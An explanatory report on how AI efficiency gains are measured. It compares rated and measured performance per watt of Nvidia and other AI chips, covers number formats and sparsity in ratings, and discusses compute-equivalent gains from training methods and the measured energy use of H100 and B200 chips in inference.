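# Efficiency gains in AI chips and in training methods: how much they add and how they are measured

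## What efficiency means for chips and for training methods

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips that do arithmetic very quickly and use a lot of electricity. Developers get more from that electricity by using newer chips, which carry out more operations for the same energy, and better training methods, which produce an equally able model with fewer operations. Anyone who forecasts AI's abilities or its demand for power has to estimate both gains and combine them.

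Published estimates are hard to combine because the word "efficiency" covers several quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), discusses three nearly equal estimates of yearly progress. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one, so the third does not confirm the other two.

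### Operations, energy and number formats

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and using it mostly means multiplying and adding. The unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. People in the field often call computation "compute".

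Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Each chip has a power limit, the most it may draw in sustained operation. Dividing the chip's maximum FLOP/s by this limit gives its rated performance per watt. The seconds cancel, so this is also its rated FLOP per joule. For example, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) lists Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, with a maximum of 121 TFLOP/s and a power limit of 72 watts. That works out to about 1.7 trillion FLOP per joule.

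That peak applies to 16-bit numbers. A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 and BF16 use sixteen, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. With fewer bits, the chip moves less data and completes more operations per second and per joule, but the numbers are less precise. Nvidia's A100 is rated at 156 TFLOP/s on its fast path for 32-bit work and 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Comparing one chip at 16 bits with another at 8 therefore mixes the gain from a better chip with the gain from a coarser format. Developers can limit the loss of precision. In MXFP8, an eight-bit format, a block of numbers shares one scaling factor. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters.

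Data-sheet ratings are theoretical peaks. Real workloads fall short of them because chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for software to schedule the next piece of work. Utilisation (often MFU, for model FLOPs utilisation) is the share of the peak that a workload achieves:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ rated FLOP/s

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, a piece of text that is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Two of these are the multiplication and addition done as the text passes forward through the model, and the other four come from working backwards to find how each parameter should change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run in which steady utilisation was 21% of a rated 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip, so each chip delivered about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work. The "GPU utilization"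 shown by monitoring software is a different measure (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip). It is only the share of time in which the chip is running something, so it can be near 100% while the chip does little useful arithmetic.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

A model requires computation at three stages. In pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text using a huge and varied collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers.

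Training is a one-time cost, while inference costs recur with every question, and developers can spend less on one by spending more on the other. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. It solves harder problems than a model that answers at once, but it produces many more tokens per question. A developer can also have a model generate a hundred candidate solutions and let a second program pick the best. That may raise test scores as much as a larger training run would, but it adds to the cost of inference instead.

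### Four quantities that share one name

| Quantity | Typical unit | What a fair comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated performance per watt | FLOP/s per watt | Number format |
| Useful work per joule | Tokens or useful FLOP per joule | Model, task and the equipment whose energy counts |
| Training computation for a fixed ability | FLOP | Score on a stated test |
| Inference cost for a fixed ability | Joules or dollars per answer | Score on a stated test |

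Rated performance per watt comes from a data sheet, whereas useful work per joule is measured on a real task and so accounts for utilisation and actual power draw. For inference, operators often express useful work per joule as throughput per megawatt, the tokens a system processes per second for each megawatt it draws. A million tokens per second per megawatt equals one token per joule.

Rated and measured efficiency can differ widely, partly because a chip's power draw does not fall in proportion to its utilisation. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory does far less useful work, but Enskat and Wiesner found that it still draws much of its usual power. Better software can therefore increase useful work per joule without changing the chip's rating. Measured efficiency also depends on where power is measured, because a chip's own sensors leave out the rest of the server,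 and a meter at the server leaves out the building's cooling.

The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability depends on methods and data. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* because counting FLOP isolates the effect of the method. They point out that the dollar cost of training also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) likewise separates the computation needed for a given performance from the amount of computation a dollar buys.

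Inference cost for a fixed ability depends on model size, tokens per answer and hardware. If it is measured as a price, it also depends on the seller's margin. Inference cost can fall even when training computation does not. For example, a developer may spend more on training a small model so that it matches a larger one, then run it cheaply for years.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on one test may be a much bigger improvement than a five-point gain on another, so raw scores cannot be used to compare methods. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore express each improvement as the amount of extra training computation that would have achieved the same result. Training computation suits this purpose because performance rises with it fairly regularly. Researchers call the curves fitted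 to this relationship scaling laws.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method over an old one. If the old method reaches a given level on a chosen measure of performance with C FLOP of training, and the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C) FLOP, then the gain at C is f(C). A new method that needs a third of the computation has a gain of 3.

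Such a figure compares one method with another, so it has no meaning until someone names the old method. Both methods need proper tuning, since a poorly tuned baseline wastes computation and makes the new method look better than it is. The figure also applies to only one performance measure. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, may improve its arithmetic as much as a large increase in training computation would, but not improve its translation at all. If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no amount of computation would close the gap, so the gain is undefined.

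Papers also differ in which method's budget they start from. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget. They take a model that uses the improvement and C FLOP of training, estimate the larger amount C′ that the old method would need to match it, and report C′/C. The formal definition starts from the old method's budget. The two approaches give the same answer if f is constant, but different answers if the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its gain changes with the amount of computation. Suppose f is 10 at 10²² FLOP and 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The same pair of methods then has two possible gains "at 10²² FLOP". The old method with 10²² FLOP matches the new one with 10²¹, a gain of 10, while the new method with 10²² FLOP matches the old one with 10²⁴, a gain of 100.

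### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. It is the amount of computation the reference method would have needed to match the run, so the gain must be measured starting from the new method's budget. In the example just given, a run of 10²² FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old one.

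Hernandez and Brown asked how much computation it would have taken to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. They allowed for more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Any such number needs a reference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" as a complete statement, since it names both a model and a measure. (Loss is the model's average error in predicting text, and lower is better.)

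Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) splits effective compute into effective parameters and effective data. If a new method makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth one and a half, effective compute triples. Effective data can grow without any change to the text, because a better method may extract more from each token.

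### When chip gains and method gains multiply

In an invented example, a training run needs 2.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips that deliver one trillion useful FLOP per joule. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an energy use of 2.16 × 10¹² joules, or 600 megawatt-hours. A new chip would do twice as much work per joule, and a new method would need a third as much computation.

| Energy of the run | Old chip | New chip |
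|---|---|---|
| Old method | 600 MWh | 300 MWh |
| New method | 200 MWh | 100 MWh |

With both changes, the run uses a sixth of the original energy. The factors multiply because energy is the number of operations divided by the operations per joule. The method changes only the number of operations, and the chip changes only the operations per joule.

This holds only if the new chip does twice as much useful work per joule on this training run. If utilisation drops on the new chip, a doubled rating gives less than twice the useful work per joule.

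The new method must also run as well on the hardware as the old one did, and some methods do not. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, but it still has to store and update all of them. Tao and colleagues' training system at first suited ordinary models, and its throughput fell as they added sub-networks, even though the useful arithmetic per token hardly changed. On such a system, a threefold saving in FLOP would have saved less than two-thirds of the energy. Conversely, FlashAttention, which reorganises how a chip reads and writes memory, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, as Gundlach and colleagues note, so a measure in FLOP misses the gain.

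Each improvement must be counted in only one of the two factors. A move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for example, could count as a better use of the chip or as a better training method, but not both. Hernandez and Brown left lower precision and higher utilisation out of their method factor. The method's factor of three also has to apply at the size of the run in question and at the same final ability.

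### Software progress, catch-up progress and the frontier

A training run can need less computation because of a better method, such as rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the position of each word), or because of better training text, such as web text with low-quality pages filtered out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the combined fall in training computation "software progress" and the part that comes from methods alone "algorithmic progress". Many authors, however, use "algorithmic progress" for the whole, so one has to check what a given estimate includes. The two parts are hard to separate in practice because performance is usually measured as the error on a particular collection of text.

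Estimates also differ in whether they measure catch-up progress or progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI) published in December 2025, draws this distinction. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Researchers measure it using release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the highest ability anyone can reach, for a given growth in computation. Measuring it requires an estimate of how well the old method would perform at today's scale, because nobody has trained a model that way. Researchers train a series of smaller models with the old method, fit a curve to their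 performance and extend it to today's scale, so the estimate depends on how accurate the extended curve is.

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is attainable and often know roughly how the leader got there. They can also use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Training the student may take little computation, but the teacher must exist first, so distillation does not directly advance the frontier. Distillation also makes effective compute harder to define. Epoch AI observes that analysts usually count only the student's training, so the teacher's computation shows up as an efficiency gain.

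Frontier gains are arguably larger than catch-up gains. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go. They guess that this could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's computation or more. Catch-up figures leave out any such saving because they start from the first model that has the ability.

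## Rated performance per watt of Nvidia's chips, from V100 to Rubin

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the AI chip market through this decade, so its data sheets cover much of the hardware in use. Between the V100 of 2017 and Rubin, which Nvidia began selling in 2026, rated performance per watt rose about fourfold for 16-bit numbers and about 37-fold if each chip uses the shortest floating-point format it supports.

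### Dense ratings from the data sheets

Many of Nvidia's headline ratings assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four neighbouring parameters in a model are zero. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip the multiplications for those zeros, which are half the total. Nvidia counts this as a doubling of throughput, although the chip performs no more arithmetic. Ordinary models lack this pattern, so a fair comparison uses the "dense" ratings, which assume no skipping. For 16-bit work, Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists only the sparse figure, 1,979 TFLOP/s, with a note that the rating without sparsity is half as high. Comparing that figure with the A100's dense 312 TFLOP/s would make the H100 look 6.3 times as fast, but by the dense ratings it is 3.2 times as fast.

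Rubin's 4-bit ratings are 50,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity and 35,000 without, so the sparse figure is not always double the dense one. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* repeated Nvidia's promise of five times the inference performance of the previous generation. That factor compares Rubin's sparse rating with the previous generation's dense rating of 10,000 TFLOP/s. Comparing the dense ratings gives a factor of 3.5.

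The table uses dense ratings only.

| Chip | Year | Process | Power limit (W) | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | Lowest floating-point format | TFLOP/s per watt in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 300 | 125 | 0.42 | FP16 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 400 | 312 | 0.78 | FP16 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4N | 700 | 990 | 1.41 | FP8 | 2.83 |
| B200 | 2024 | TSMC 4NP | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.25 | FP4 | 9.0 |
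| B200 (GB200 version) | 2024 | TSMC 4NP | 1,200 | 2,500 | 2.08 | FP4 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | TSMC 4NP | 1,400 | 2,500 | 1.79 | FP4 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | TSMC N3P | 2,300 | 4,000 | 1.74 | FP4 | 15.2 |

The V100's ratings come from the data sheet that Nvidia (2019) issued late in the chip's life. The launch sheet, Nvidia's *Tesla V100* (2017), listed 120 TFLOP/s. The A100's ratings come from Nvidia's data sheet, and its 7 nm process is documented in slides by ALCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Nvidia's October 2025 Blackwell data sheet covers both versions of the B200, including the GB200, which is for liquid-cooled racks and has a higher power limit. For the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, the power limit and 4-bit rating come from an Nvidia technical article, and the 16-bit rating comes from Epoch AI's hardware table.

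Rubin's power limit is the least certain figure. Nvidia's specification page lists the chip's performance ratings but not its power limit. The 2,300 watts and the N3P process come from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud provider CUDO Compute. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, lists two power settings of about 1,800 and 2,300 watts. If the chip reached its full ratings at 1,800 watts, it would deliver 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt at 16 bits and 19.4 at 4 bits. Nvidia also plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip for all the equipment. If the chips drew 2,300 watts, that would leave 200 watts per chip for general-purpose processors, networking and cooling, so Nvidia probably expects the chips to run below 2,300 watts.

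Rated performance per watt also differs between versions of the same chip. The table uses the versions that Nvidia builds into multi-chip servers and racks. The A100 also comes as a plug-in card with the same 312 TFLOP/s rating but a power limit of 250 watts, which gives 1.25 TFLOP/s per watt instead of 0.78. The card may not sustain that rate, because Nvidia calculates peak ratings at the boost clock, a speed that a chip holds only while power and temperature allow. The rated gain from V100 to A100 is 2.8-fold for the plug-in cards, compared with 1.9-fold for the server versions.

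### Gains at a constant format and at the lowest format

| Step | Gain per watt at 16 bits | Gain per watt at each chip's lowest format |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| A100 to H100 | 1.8× | 3.6× |
| H100 to B200 | 1.6× | 3.2× |
| B200 (GB200 version) to B300 | 0.86× | 1.3× |
| B300 to Rubin | 0.97× | 1.4× |
| V100 to Rubin | 4.2× | 37× |

At 16 bits, rated performance per watt peaked with the B200. The B300 has the same 16-bit rating as the GB200 version of the B200, but its power limit is 200 watts higher. Rubin's 16-bit rating rose no faster than its power. If Rubin keeps its full rating at 1,800 watts, it roughly matches the B200's performance per watt.

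The hardware kept improving, but Nvidia put its effort into shorter number formats. At eight bits, the ratio rose from 2.8 TFLOP/s per watt for the H100 to 4.5 for the B200, dipped to 3.6 for the B300, and reached 7.6 for Rubin. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit ratings are about 3.5 times those of the GB200 version of the B200, while its 16-bit rating is only about 1.6 times as high. A developer who trains in BF16 therefore gains much less from the new chip than one who can train in FP8.

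Nvidia's claim that the B300 has 7.5 times the performance of the H100 combines three gains. It compares 15,000 TFLOP/s at four bits on the B300 with about 2,000 at eight bits on the H100. The change of format accounts for a factor of 3, since the B300 runs three times as fast at four bits as at eight. Doubling the power limit accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.25 is the gain in performance per watt at a constant format.

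The lowest-format column also depends on the choice to leave out integer formats, which store whole numbers. The A100 can multiply 4-bit integers at 1,248 trillion operations per second, or 3.1 trillion per joule. The H100's best rating, at eight bits, is 2.8 trillion per joule. Counting integers would turn the 3.6-fold gain from A100 to H100 into a slight loss. AI developers still treat FP8 as a real advance because floating-point formats cover a wider range of values, which makes them easier to use in training.

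### Where the gains come from

A chip spends energy switching transistors on and off and charging the wires between them. To a good approximation,

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

where activity is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle and capacitance measures how much charge each switch moves. A chip can do more per joule if each switch moves less charge or runs at a lower voltage, or if the chip needs fewer switches for the same arithmetic.

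Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, the H100 80 billion, the B200 208 billion and Rubin 336 billion. From A100 to H100, the count rose 1.5 times but the 16-bit rating rose 3.2 times, so each transistor contributed about twice as many FLOP/s. Most of the increase in the rating therefore came from design and clock speed. Similarly, the B200 has 1.6 times the H100's 16-bit performance per watt, even though its manufacturing process, 4NP, is closely related to the H100's 4N. Process names such as "7 nm" label generations and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.

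**Matrix units.** An ordinary arithmetic unit takes an instruction, fetches two numbers, combines them and stores the result. Handling the instruction and the numbers can use more energy than the arithmetic. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores with the V100 to spread that energy over more arithmetic. With one instruction, a Tensor Core multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds the result to a third, so each fetch supplies numbers for many multiplications. Most of the computation in a language model consists of such grid multiplications.

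Tensor Cores are several times faster than the ordinary units on the same chip when both use the same format. In Epoch AI's table, the V100 reaches 31 TFLOP/s at 16 bits on its ordinary units and 125 on its Tensor Cores. The corresponding figures are 78 and 312 for the A100, and about 130 and 990 for the H100. Later Tensor Cores also handle larger grids. Nvidia reports that one matrix operation involved eight threads (parallel streams of instructions) on the V100 and 128 on the H100.

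According to an Nvidia presentation at the Hot Chips conference (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), each of the B200's processing blocks completes 4,096 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, twice as many as a block on the H100. The B200's 16-bit rating is 2.27 times the H100's. The extra work per block accounts for a factor of 2, and a larger number of blocks and a faster clock together account for the remaining factor of 1.14.

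**Shorter number formats.** Shorter numbers require less data movement and smaller circuits to multiply. On the A100, the rate doubles each time the format is halved, from 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 624 for 8-bit integers and 1,248 for 4-bit integers. Recent chips depart from this pattern because Nvidia gives more of the chip to the formats it expects customers to use. Rubin's rate is 4.4 times as high at 8 bits as at 16, and the B300's triples from 8 bits to 4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia achieved the B300's 4-bit gain by reducing performance on 8-bit integers and on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need.

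**Memory and packaging.** Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 64-bit fetch, and only a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These values are for an old 45 nm process, and current memory is more efficient, but they find that the gap has not closed as fast as logic has improved. Nvidia has therefore put more memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The on-chip cache grew from 6 megabytes on the V100 to 40 on the A100. On the B200 and B300, each processing block has 256 kilobytes reserved for its Tensor Cores, and neighbouring blocks can share the numbers they fetch.

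Better memory mostly raises utilisation, not the rating itself. The roofline model, a standard tool for this, sets an upper bound:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bytes fetched per second × FLOP per byte)

The H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. When a model writes an answer for one user, it uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token. That is one FLOP per byte, which caps the H100 at 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users at once raises this cap, because the chip can then fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them.

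From V100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 21-fold, from 0.9 to 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Rated performance rose 32-fold in 16-bit format and 280-fold in the lowest-precision format.

### Why power per chip rose

A chip's rated speed is its power limit multiplied by its rated performance per watt. From the V100 to Rubin, the rated 16-bit speed of one chip rose 32-fold. The power limit rose 7.7-fold, from 300 to 2,300 watts, and performance per watt rose 4.2-fold, so extra power contributed more to the increase than efficiency did.

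Part of the rise in power per chip comes from putting two dies, or pieces of silicon, in what counts as one chip. The machines that print circuits cannot make a die larger than about 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's dies were already near that size, so it built the B200 from two large dies joined by a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second. The B200 draws up to 500 watts per die, less than the 700 watts of the single-die H100. Rubin also has two main dies but draws about 1,150 watts for each, ignoring the rest of the package, so the number of dies does not explain the whole increase.

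Nvidia also runs its chips faster than the most efficient speed. A higher clock frequency usually needs a higher voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage, so each additional gain in speed takes more energy than the last. The 1,200-watt version of the B200 has a 20% higher power limit than the 1,000-watt version, but every rating from 16 bits down to four is only 11% higher. At 16 bits, the last 200 watts add 1.25 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with an average of 2.25 for the first 1,000.

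Buyers accept this because electricity is only part of their cost. They get more work from an expensive chip by running it harder, and a job that fits on fewer chips spends less time sending data between them. Air cooling limited this approach. Nvidia sells the 1,000-watt B200 in air-cooled servers but puts the 1,200-watt version in liquid-cooled racks, and CUDO Compute lists liquid cooling as a requirement for Rubin.

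### Epoch AI's trend estimates

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast efficiency improves across the industry. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the FLOP/s per watt of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3), which is about 26% a year. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. Over a decade, efficiency would rise tenfold at the slower rate and 29-fold at the faster one.

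The estimates measure different things. The 2023 study fitted its trend to the FP32 performance of 43 chips, meaning 32-bit arithmetic on their ordinary units. The trend therefore excludes Tensor Cores and shorter number formats, which the study treated as an additional gain. Moving from FP32 to 16-bit matrix work raised a chip's peak rate about eightfold on average, and about 15-fold on the H100.

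The most efficient chip depends on the number format. At FP32, the most efficient chip in the study was the L40, an Nvidia graphics card, with 0.30 TFLOP/s per watt. The H100 reached only about 0.10 because so much of its silicon is devoted to Tensor Cores. For 16-bit matrix work, however, the H100 is more than twice as efficient as the L40.

The 2024 analysis covered only leading chips, included Google's TPUs and reported current efficiency for 16-bit matrix work. Its choice of chips and its use of the 16-bit format probably both make its trend steeper. Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which had no Tensor Cores, reached about 21 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the V100 reached 125 a year later. A trend line that spans this jump includes the one-time gain from adding Tensor Cores.

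For a fixed number format, the data sheets agree better with the slower estimate. 16-bit performance per watt grew about 26% a year from the V100 to the H100. 8-bit performance per watt grew about 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin, if Rubin's power limit is 2,300 watts. A forecast of 40% a year therefore depends on gains from another source, such as further moves to shorter formats.

All these figures depend on chips' power limits. Epoch AI, which calculated efficiency from these limits, warns that manufacturers set them with different safety margins and that they are not the same as average consumption. According to the 2023 study, the limit is a reasonable approximation for data-centre chips, which run almost continuously, but is unsuitable for exact comparisons.

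A later update from Epoch AI, which includes the B300, finds that 16-bit performance per chip, measured in FLOP/s, has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. This figure cannot replace either of the efficiency estimates, because it includes gains that come from chips drawing more power.

### Chips from Google, AMD and Meta

The 16-bit ratings of Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), which are built around large matrix units, have grown about as fast as those of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's table lists the TPU v2 of 2017 at 45 TFLOP/s and the TPU v6e of 2024 at about 920, a 20-fold rise. Nvidia's rating rose 18-fold from the V100 to the B200, over nearly the same years. The v6e's per-chip rating is close to that of the H100, which came out about two years earlier.

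AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has a 16-bit rating of about 1,300 TFLOP/s, roughly a third higher than the H100's. Its rated performance per watt would exceed the H100's at any power limit below about 920 watts, but would exceed the B200's only at a limit below 580 watts.

In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the most efficient chip for 16-bit matrix work was Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt. The MTIA's 16-bit rating is about 180 TFLOP/s, which implies a power draw of around 85 watts. Nvidia's 72-watt L4 also has higher rated performance per watt than the H100. Small chips do well on this measure partly because their makers do not run them at high clock speeds, but a large model needs many of them, along with the equipment to connect them.

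### How far the gains can continue

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At its 4-bit rating, Rubin uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, some 20 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, so the minimum per operation is higher, but it is still too far below Rubin's energy use to constrain a forecast for the next decade.

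Moving data is a nearer constraint. Patel and Singh cite figures of 80 to 160 picojoules for fetching a single 4-bit number from memory, while Rubin's rating implies 0.07 picojoules per operation. Even if current memory needed only a tenth of the energy they cite, one fetch would use as much as 100 to 250 operations. Making arithmetic more efficient then saves less and less energy. If moving data took half of a chip's energy, for example, arithmetic that used no energy at all would only double the chip's efficiency. Patel and Singh consider computing inside or next to the memory the most promising near-term response.

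Developers will run out of shorter number formats sooner. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, and its length can be halved just twice more, to two bits and then to one. If each halving doubled the rate, the total remaining gain would be fourfold. Intermediate lengths may not help, since Tirumala and Wong list the same rate for 6-bit and 8-bit numbers on the B200.

Very short numbers also need extra information to remain usable. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per number. NVFP4 therefore takes up 1.8 times less memory than FP8 instead of two times less. With the same scaling factors, a 2-bit format would need 2.5 bits per number, again 1.8 times less than NVFP4.

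Accuracy may rule out these steps before the hardware does. Nvidia states that NVFP4's accuracy in inference is often within about 1% of FP8's. Tirumala and Wong list rounding noise, a narrow range of values and differences in how much error layers tolerate among the difficulties of low precision. Hardware support also doesn't prove that a format is useful. The A100 could multiply 4-bit integers and single bits, but the B200's data sheet lists neither.

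Nvidia's lowest floating-point format went from 16 bits in 2017 to eight in 2022 and four in 2024, an average of three and a half years per halving. At that pace, the last two halvings, to two bits and then one, would come by about 2031. Rubin stayed at four bits. If later chips do too, further gains will have to come from manufacturing, chip design and memory, which have produced improvements closer to 26–28% a year than 40%.

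## H100 and B200 compared by measured energy use

The B200's rated performance per watt is 1.6 times the H100's in the same number format. The measured gain in energy efficiency when running language models is typically about the same. Individual results range from a more than fivefold gain to a clear loss, depending on the model, how many requests the chip handles at once and how fast each user must receive the answer.

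### Measurements at equal latency

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used for inference on H100 and B200 chips by 46 models, including image and video generators. They tested 1,858 configurations, varying the number of chips and the batch size, the number of requests processed together. The language models ran on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Most used 16-bit numbers, and the researchers also tested 8-bit versions where developers had released them.

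The researchers used a tool called Zeus to measure the GPUs' energy use. They waited until each system was running at its full batch size, then divided the energy by the tokens generated. Their results therefore exclude periods of lighter load and the energy used by all the equipment around the GPUs.

Larger batches save energy but make each user wait longer, so a fair comparison has to apply the same limit on waiting time to each chip. Chung and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds on the median time between tokens. For each chip and limit, they picked the configuration that met the limit with the least energy per token.

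The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models. The median saving was 35%, and the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. A 35% saving means about 1.5 times as much work per joule (1/0.65).

| Measure | B200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | 1.6× |
| Rated FLOP/s per watt, each chip's lowest format | 3.2× |
| Measured tokens per joule, median | 1.5× |
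| Measured tokens per joule, range | 0.65× to 5.6× |

The median measured gain is close to the rated gain for a constant number format and half the rated gain for the lowest-precision format. But it gives every comparison equal weight, and the same models appear more than once under different latency limits. An operator who mostly serves one large model could see a very different gain.

The B200's median energy saving over the H100 was 15% for image generators and 4% for video generators. Some of these models fit easily on one H100 and are too small to use a B200's full capacity.

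The saving also applies only to the GPUs, which use 50–70% of a data centre's energy. If their share is 60% and everything else uses as much energy per token as before, a 35% saving on the GPUs cuts the total by 21%, and work per joule rises only 1.27-fold. If the energy for cooling and other equipment falls by the same proportion as the GPUs' energy, the gain stays near 1.5-fold. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, a guide to the firm's own test results, separates measured energy from "all-in" figures that include the facility's overhead.

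### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so each parameter it fetches from memory serves many tokens. Reading is arithmetic-limited, meaning that the chip's FLOP/s determine the speed. Writing the answer is memory-limited, because the model produces one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters again for each. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that a chip draws high power briefly while reading and lower power over many steps while writing.

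Requests in the same batch can share each fetch of the parameters, but they cannot share everything. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Each request has its own cache, which the model consults for every new token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the size of one request's cache, with 16-bit numbers, is

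cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 counts the two kinds of entry, keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Heads are the parallel units each layer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Each extra request adds another cache to read, so this part of the work stays memory-limited at any batch size, whereas multiplying by the parameters can become arithmetic-limited in a large batch. Reading a prompt is usually arithmetic-limited too, but *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) describes reading very short prompts as mostly memory-limited.

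Writing the answer usually takes most of the energy. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), total energy rose almost linearly with the number of tokens written, and reading the prompt added a negligible amount. A task with a long prompt and a short answer, such as summarising a document, would use a larger share of its energy on reading.

Memory bandwidth might therefore predict measured gains better than rated FLOP/s. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 1.43 times its power limit, so bandwidth per watt rose 1.7-fold, while rated 16-bit FLOP/s per watt rose 1.6-fold. These two gains are too similar for the measured median of 1.5 to show which mattered more.

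The H200 provides some evidence that more and faster memory reduces energy use. It belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the H200 used 16 to 39 percent less energy per token than the H100 on Meta's Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. However, the two chips were on different types of board, so memory may not explain the whole saving.

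### Batch size and idle power

*The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts an H100's power draw at about 300 watts with one request in progress and 600 watts with 128, based on earlier measurements. Handling 128 times as many requests takes only twice the power, but each step also takes longer, so energy per token falls by much less than a factor of 64. Chung and colleagues still found that larger batches could cut it by a factor of three to five.

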